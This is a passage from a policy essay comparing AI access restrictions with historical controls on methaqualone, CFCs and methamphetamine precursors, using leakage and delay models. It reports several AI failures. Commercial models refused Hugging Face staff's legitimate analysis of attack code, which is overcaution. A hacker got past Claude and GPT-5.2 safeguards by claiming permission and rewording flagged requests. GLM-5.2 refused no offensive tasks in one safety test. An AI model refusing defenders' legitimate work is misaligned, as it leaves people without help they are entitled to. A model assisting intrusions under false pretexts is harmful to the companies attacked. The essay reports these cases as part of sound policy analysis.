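| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to the old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |
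| Treatment admissions | Fell 35 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 percent | Near the old level within 18 months |

Emergency-room figures published by Santa Cruz County (1998) fit this pattern. Methamphetamine cases rose 261 percent between 1991 and 1994 and were still rising in early 1995, but fell in the second half of that year. Health researchers in San Diego, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco reported a shortage at the time, so it is unlikely that the hospitals had just changed how they recorded cases.

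The shutdown had very large effects because a few suppliers dominated the market, but traffickers soon replaced them. Cold remedies remained legal and millions of people wanted them, so many lawful businesses still had pseudoephedrine to divert. By contrast, the authorities had eliminated methaqualone production because few people needed it as a medicine.

Later laws restricted what shops could sell. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent but finds no evidence that people used less of the drug. Large producers in Mexico took over the supply. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* reports that the price of a pure gram in the United States fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while purity rose from 56 to 92 percent.

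*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug precursors and judged that 14 had worked, for anywhere from a few months to seven years. The 23 that failed targeted chemicals that drug makers weren't using, focused on small producers, or left suppliers free to find new sources and routes. In 7 of the studies, there was a high risk that some other event had affected the results.

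### Five conditions

The three cases suggest five conditions that help a control to hold.

| Condition | Methaqualone | CFCs | Methamphetamine precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but many resellers |
| Continuing need for supply | Yes | Yes, until old equipment wore out | Yes |
| Detectable violation | Yes, through shipping papers | Yes, but after several years | Partly, because lawful trade hid it |
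| Acceptable legal substitute | Yes, other sleeping pills | Yes | No |
| Willing producers and states | Yes, under pressure | Yes, with payments | Partly |

Few producers and a continuing need for supply were not enough to keep methamphetamine scarce. The two controls that lasted also had legal substitutes and more cooperation from producers and governments. We cannot tell from three cases which of these conditions is essential. A substitute may sometimes be enough, since illegal Bt cotton in Gujarat lost most of its market share with very little policing once legal seed became cheap and good.

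A substitute has to be acceptable to the regulator as well as the buyer. The new refrigerants cooled cars while destroying little or no ozone. A substitute as harmful as CFCs would have ended the smuggling without reducing the damage to the ozone layer.

### Applying the conditions to AI

| Condition | Weights | Distillation | Chips | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes for the best closed models | No, many companies can do it | Yes | Yes for the best closed models |
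| Continuing need for supply | No, except to keep up with new models | Only while collecting answers | Yes, but each chip lasts for years | Yes, for every request |
| Detectable violation | Only if someone sells or publishes the copy | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Acceptable legal substitute | For ordinary uses | Yes, other training data | Weak, slower chips | For ordinary uses |
| Willing producers and states | Developers yes, rival states no | American developers yes, China no | Mixed | Providers yes, China hardly |

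Only a handful of companies hold the weights of the most capable closed models or sell access to them, and a few factories make the chips. Distillation is different because anyone with enough accounts can collect a model's answers.

Hosted access depends on continuing supply more than any of the historical goods did. A garage could use up a canister of CFCs without needing the seller again, but a customer of Claude needs Anthropic's computers for each new answer. Smuggled chips keep working for years, so cutting off the supply of new ones takes effect slowly. A company that distils a model needs access only until it has enough answers to train its own.

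Stolen weights keep working without further supply, but they go out of date. The LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023 would be of little use to a company competing with today's best models. To keep up, the company would have to steal new weights every few months. Someone who wants one dangerous ability does not need to keep stealing, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so after better models appear, unless the hospital improves its defences.

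No AI restriction has a detection method as good as the air monitoring stations that detected CFC-11, which didn't need the producers' cooperation and would eventually detect any large leak. The theft of model weights may go unnoticed unless someone sells or publishes them. Providers can look for distillation and resale in their own records, but Anthropic reported distillation campaigns only after millions of exchanges had taken place. In the Super Micro case, dummy servers allegedly fooled chip inspectors.

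Legal substitutes are plentiful for ordinary work. A programmer in Beijing who loses access to Claude can use a Chinese model, and a company that can't distil Claude can train on an open-weight model's answers or buy data. Chip buyers have weaker options because the chips they can legally buy are slower. But substitutes help protect a restriction only if they lack the ability that prompted it. Like the new refrigerants, an open-weight model that writes good software can meet demand without causing the harm behind the restriction, but not if it can also break into company networks, as Kimi K3 did once in a simulation.

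Of the conditions these controls shared, AI meets cooperation between states least well. Hungary gave up a drug it didn't use, China received money to close its CFC plants, and DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs. In each case the cooperating party lost little or gained something. American controls on AI would require the Chinese government to act against its own companies for obtaining technology it wants them to have. Shaming China worked in 1982, but China had much less at stake in methaqualone exports than it has in AI.

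Anthropic has more reason to stop resale and distillation than Nvidia has to stop smuggling, although Nvidia's new tracking requirement suggests that it can be brought to cooperate somewhat because it needs the US government's goodwill. Taiwan has also prosecuted alleged chip smugglers.

Hosted access therefore meets the most conditions today, followed by chips and then distillation. Stolen weights meet the fewest, and a developer can do little after a theft, so it has to prevent the first one.

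Detection is the condition most likely to improve. The defence bill before Congress would probably require location checks on exported chips, and providers have strengthened their defences against distillation. The condition weakening fastest is the small number of producers, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months and anyone with enough chips can supply them. Smaller models may also weaken chip controls. If Z.AI is right about GLM-5.4's performance for its size, a buyer could do the same work with far fewer smuggled chips.

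## Does the argument from past bans to AI go through?

History is a popular argument against restricting AI. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, compares open-weight models to the encryption software that escaped American export controls in the 1990s. Written out in full, this kind of argument has four premises:

1. When the law bans something that many people strongly want, an illegal supply appears.
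2. Many people strongly want restricted AI.
3. AI resembles the goods that leaked in the respects that made them leak.
4. Leakage on the scale of those cases defeats the purpose of a restriction.

Therefore, restricting AI fails.

### Which bans get studied

A collection of famous gray markets is good evidence of how bans leak, but not of how often they do, because gray markets attract reporters, economists and prosecutors, while a ban that works leaves little to study. Suppose governments imposed 100 bans, 20 of them leaked badly, and a writer collected ten famous gray markets. All ten would come from leaky bans, and the collection would look the same if 80 bans had leaked.

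Estimating how often bans work requires a list of bans chosen without regard to how they turned out. Giommoni and colleagues come closest with their review of drug precursor controls, in which they judged that 14 of 37 had worked. But their review covers only drug controls, and only those that someone had chosen to evaluate.

Premise 1 also becomes true by definition if the only evidence of strong demand for a good is the illegal trade in it. Legal sales before the ban are a more independent measure of demand. Alcohol, CFCs and methaqualone all had large legal markets. Bootleggers replaced much of the legal alcohol supply, but CFCs and methaqualone nearly disappeared.

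Supporters of the argument can reply that the bias also runs the other way, since a well-hidden trade looks like a successful ban. Illegal CFC-11 production, for example, went unreported for about five years. They can also note that premise 1 requires only some illegal supply, which appeared even where controls worked. In this weak form the premise is almost certainly true, and AI already has resellers and chip smugglers. But a restriction can work despite some illegal supply, so the weaker premise 1 is, the more the argument depends on premise 4.

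### Two kinds of demand

Demand for restricted AI is strong, and it comes from large companies as well as students and programmers. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) lists Ant Group and ByteDance among the companies that reportedly accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services.

Most of these customers want help with ordinary work, though, and very few people want a model that can help them build a weapon or shut down a hospital. Mass demand created the gray markets in cotton seed and weight-loss drugs by giving sellers enough business to justify the risk. Those markets are poor evidence about a good that only a few hundred dangerous people want.

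Demand from harmless and dangerous buyers is hard to separate when one model serves both. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make models valuable also seem to make them dangerous. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A dangerous buyer can therefore use a supply that harmless customers pay for.

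Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can pass as a legitimate user. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was not especially skilled, and he told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When a model flagged a request, he reworded it. He used hosted models with their safeguards on, so he did not need a leaked model.

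This reply works less well for abilities that the public cannot buy. Only selected partners can use Mythos 5, so a criminal cannot pass as one of many ordinary customers. Premise 2 is therefore weakest for the models with the most dangerous abilities, at least until an open-weight model matches them. Companies publish weights largely to win ordinary users, but doing so also releases any dangerous abilities the model has.

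### Switches and hardware

One objection to premise 3 is that AI has controls that seed and drugs lacked. A provider can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and anyone who runs a large model's weights needs scarce hardware. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital or a lone criminal may be able to download the model without being able to run it.

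Scarce chips keep the newest AI abilities away from small users only for a while, because the same abilities soon become cheap to run. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

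The provider's switch works only on the provider's own model. Turning off Claude does nothing to an open-weight model that can do the same job on someone else's computers.

Premise 3 is therefore more convincing for equivalent models than for the originals. Buyers will probably not get the weights of the best closed model, so in this respect AI looks little like smuggled soybeans. But they can usually get something nearly as good within months, which is closer to the history of copied drugs, except that the substitute is usually legal.

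### How much leakage is too much?

A restriction meant to limit total use, such as the American chip controls, can succeed despite a lot of leakage, because each unit kept out is a partial success.

Preventing a single catastrophe seems to leave no room for leaks, but this is only partly true. Suppose n dangerous people get a model and each has a probability p of causing a disaster with it. If they act independently, then

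chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each person succeeds | 100 people get the model | 10 people get the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 10% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

A restriction that keeps out 90 of 100 people is very valuable if each person is unlikely to succeed, but it achieves almost nothing if each of the ten who get through is likely to succeed.

Restrictions tend to stop casual users first. Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from websites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although copies survive elsewhere. The ten who still get the model will tend to be the most skilled and determined of the hundred, so their p is probably higher than average. Premise 4 is therefore false for restrictions on total use. For catastrophic misuse, its truth depends on how much skill the misuse still requires once someone has the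 model.

### What delay is worth

Even a restriction that eventually fails can buy time. Let L be the number of months until an open-weight model can do the same job as the restricted one. Let T be the number of months until the restricted model itself leaks to the people it was meant to exclude. Those people wait for whichever comes first, so

delay = the smaller of L and T

Researchers have measured L repeatedly, and it has shrunk. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds a much shorter lag for general ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after a public closed model had reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was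 177 days behind.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models' ability by how long the tasks they can handle would take a person, and puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also finds that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is doubtful, because the new American limits on remote computing power and stronger defences against distillation should slow the companies that make the best open models.

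For a dangerous ability, the relevant L is the lag on that ability, which may be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest figure for breaking into computers. These measurements start when a closed model goes on sale. If a developer keeps a model to itself, outsiders wait longer, partly because they can't distil it without querying it.

#### A coding model that resellers offer within a week

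Suppose Anthropic releases a coding model that it refuses to sell in China. Resellers there offer it one week later (T), and an equally good open-weight model comes out three months after the release (L). The restriction then delays Chinese programmers by one week. If Anthropic closed resellers' accounts fast enough to raise T to three months, the delay would grow to three months. Further effort against resellers would not lengthen the delay, because programmers could by then use the open-weight model.

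#### A model that finds unknown flaws

Suppose a developer has a model that finds unknown software flaws and gives only selected partners access to it. An open-weight model will match it in seven months, and a thief would need 24 months to steal it. The restriction delays wider access by seven months, and doubling the thief's time to 48 months would not lengthen that delay.

In practice, nobody knows when a theft will happen. If it is equally likely in every month, with an average wait of M months, the expected delay is

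M × (1 − e^(−L/M))

With L at 7 and M at 24, this comes to 6.1 months. Doubling M to 48 raises it to 6.5, so better security adds about two weeks by making an early theft less likely.

The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose the partners find the flaws and software makers start releasing updates, so that half of the computers still at risk are fixed every two months. Of the computers vulnerable at the start, 92 percent would still be vulnerable after one week, 35 percent after three months, and 9 percent after seven months.

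Delaying access is more useful against a rival country, which has to wait again for each new model, than against a criminal who needs only one ability.

### A welfare model of withholding weights

The formula treats everyone excluded as one group, but a restriction also delays defenders. Commey's paper models this problem. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal or distil a model or buy access through a middleman. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, including the many small teams that maintain software, often lack the illegal routes open to sophisticated adversaries.

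A planner chooses among four policies and adds up the results over time, giving less weight to later years:

welfare = total of (benefits − harm) − one-time losses

In Commey's model, harm grows when adversaries have more useful AI than defenders, and it also includes misuse by opportunists. The one-time losses arise mainly because published weights can't be recalled. Commey calculated welfare for one baseline case, then varied 13 of the model's inputs to produce 2,048 combinations.

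| Policy | Welfare in the baseline case (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case, adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 61 percent of adversaries have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would have given access to the other 39 percent of adversaries and the other 50 percent of defenders, but also to nearly all the opportunists, who hardly ever find substitutes on their own. Controlled access is best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in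 the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when it is in the highest.

The percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the mechanism. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones. A government therefore cannot use the model to decide which policy to adopt. The model is more useful as a list of what a government would need to measure, such as how long defenders take to find a substitute, though nobody has measured most of these things.

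The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. For AI, the most important substitute is an open-weight release, which both groups can get on the same day. This makes their waits more equal and weakens the claim that restriction favours adversaries, though adversaries can still also use theft and resale.

Giving selected defenders a head start works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that a defender finishes in time is

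μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With the baseline rates of 2.5 and 0.95, a six-month head start succeeds 60 percent of the time. If adversaries needed only three months on average to catch up, which is close to Raschka's figure for the lag in general ability, the chance would fall to 37 percent. Even a permanent head start would raise it only to 38 percent. When open models are only about three months behind, helping defenders work faster does more good than a longer embargo.

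### Does restriction make things worse?

Gomes argues that restriction can fail to reduce risk and can even increase it, because people who lose access to a well-governed model turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled hardware, where nobody can see what they do. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

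Some evidence from AI supports this. A programmer in Beijing who loses access to Claude may turn to a reseller who logs his requests, or to a model with weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in one safety group's test.

Restrictions have also hindered defenders. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, by running GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

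But this evidence shows only that people find ways around restrictions. Whether total risk rises depends on how many dangerous users switch to another model and what they can do with it. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a hosted model and its safeguards stop 80 of them, leaving 20 who succeed. After a ban, some of the 100 switch to an open model that refuses nothing but is capable enough for only half of their plans. If 60 switch, 30 succeed, which is more than before the ban. The ban reduces the number who succeed only if fewer than 40 switch.

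Displacement also does the most damage when the hosted safeguards people leave behind work well. Those safeguards did almost nothing to stop the hacker in Addis Ababa, so little is lost when someone like him moves to an open model.

Gomes's position is milder than the paper's title suggests. Gomes accepts that access limits and export controls can reduce risks from extreme capabilities, but says this gain may disappear if people have no governed alternative. The alternative Gomes prefers is chips that can prove how their owners use them. Gomes admits that older chips would escape this system for years, but argues that the Montreal Protocol also allowed for a long transition. The comparison is imperfect because new refrigerants still cooled cars, while a chip that reports on its owner is less attractive to many buyers than one that doesn't.

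### The case for costly delay

Defenders of restriction can accept that some people will get around it and still value the delay. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for people who protect computers. Waiting also keeps the choice open, since a developer can publish weights later but cannot recall them once they are published.

Woodward and Rogoyski respond to the comparison with encryption by saying that even a restriction that ultimately fails "fails slowly". They are warning countries that depend on American AI, not defending the controls. But if being shut out for months does real harm to a country, a restriction can also do real harm to the adversary it targets.

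Restrictions can also do a lot of harm. The June 2026 order cut off allies as well as rivals, and France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria for restrictions and guaranteed access for allied defenders, which would preserve some of the delay with less harm.

Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their computers. This is good advice whether or not restrictions can slow the spread, since a delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. But a seven-month head start can be useful even if the ability eventually spreads. Uren's argument is strongest for routine hacking, because models good enough for that are already available to anyone. It is weaker for finding unknown flaws, where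 the best closed models still have a clear lead.

Developers' opinions on the subject deserve some suspicion. As Commey points out, controlled access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer. Companies that publish weights can gain customers and weaken competitors while other people are harmed by misuse.

### Predictions and the record

Another test of the history is how well it predicts what has happened with AI so far. Several of the successful predictions in the table concern resold access, which is the easiest kind of leak to observe because sellers advertise. The choice of historical cases is also biased toward what is easy to observe, so the number of successes matters less than which predictions failed or remain untested.

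| Subject | Prediction from past bans | AI record to early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Illegal supply appears quickly | Resold access was already common among some researchers in 2024 | Borne out |
| Speed | Anything that is cheap to copy soon escapes | LLaMA and Miqu leaked, but nobody has confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights | Not borne out so far |
| Price | Smuggled goods cost more where buyers have no lawful supply | Diverted chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price | Borne out |
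| Price | Illegal sellers undercut an expensive lawful version | Resold access can cost a tenth of the official price, according to 안 | Borne out |
| Quality | Buyers often get something worse than they ordered | In an audit of resellers, 11 of 24 models did not match their labels, and seven of those seemed worse | Borne out |
| Political tolerance | Officials where the buyers live leave the trade alone | Resellers work openly in a Beijing office building, as The Information reported | Borne out |
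| Political tolerance | Widespread violation leads to legalisation | The United States eased its rules on H200 chips in January 2026, but has since added controls and may soon ban Blackwell sales by law | Not borne out so far |
| Who gains access | Ordinary users and companies with money get in | Students, programmers and reportedly large companies such as ByteDance use Claude in China | Borne out |
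| Who gains access | The most dangerous buyers get in too | No public case of an excluded buyer obtaining Mythos 5 | Untested |
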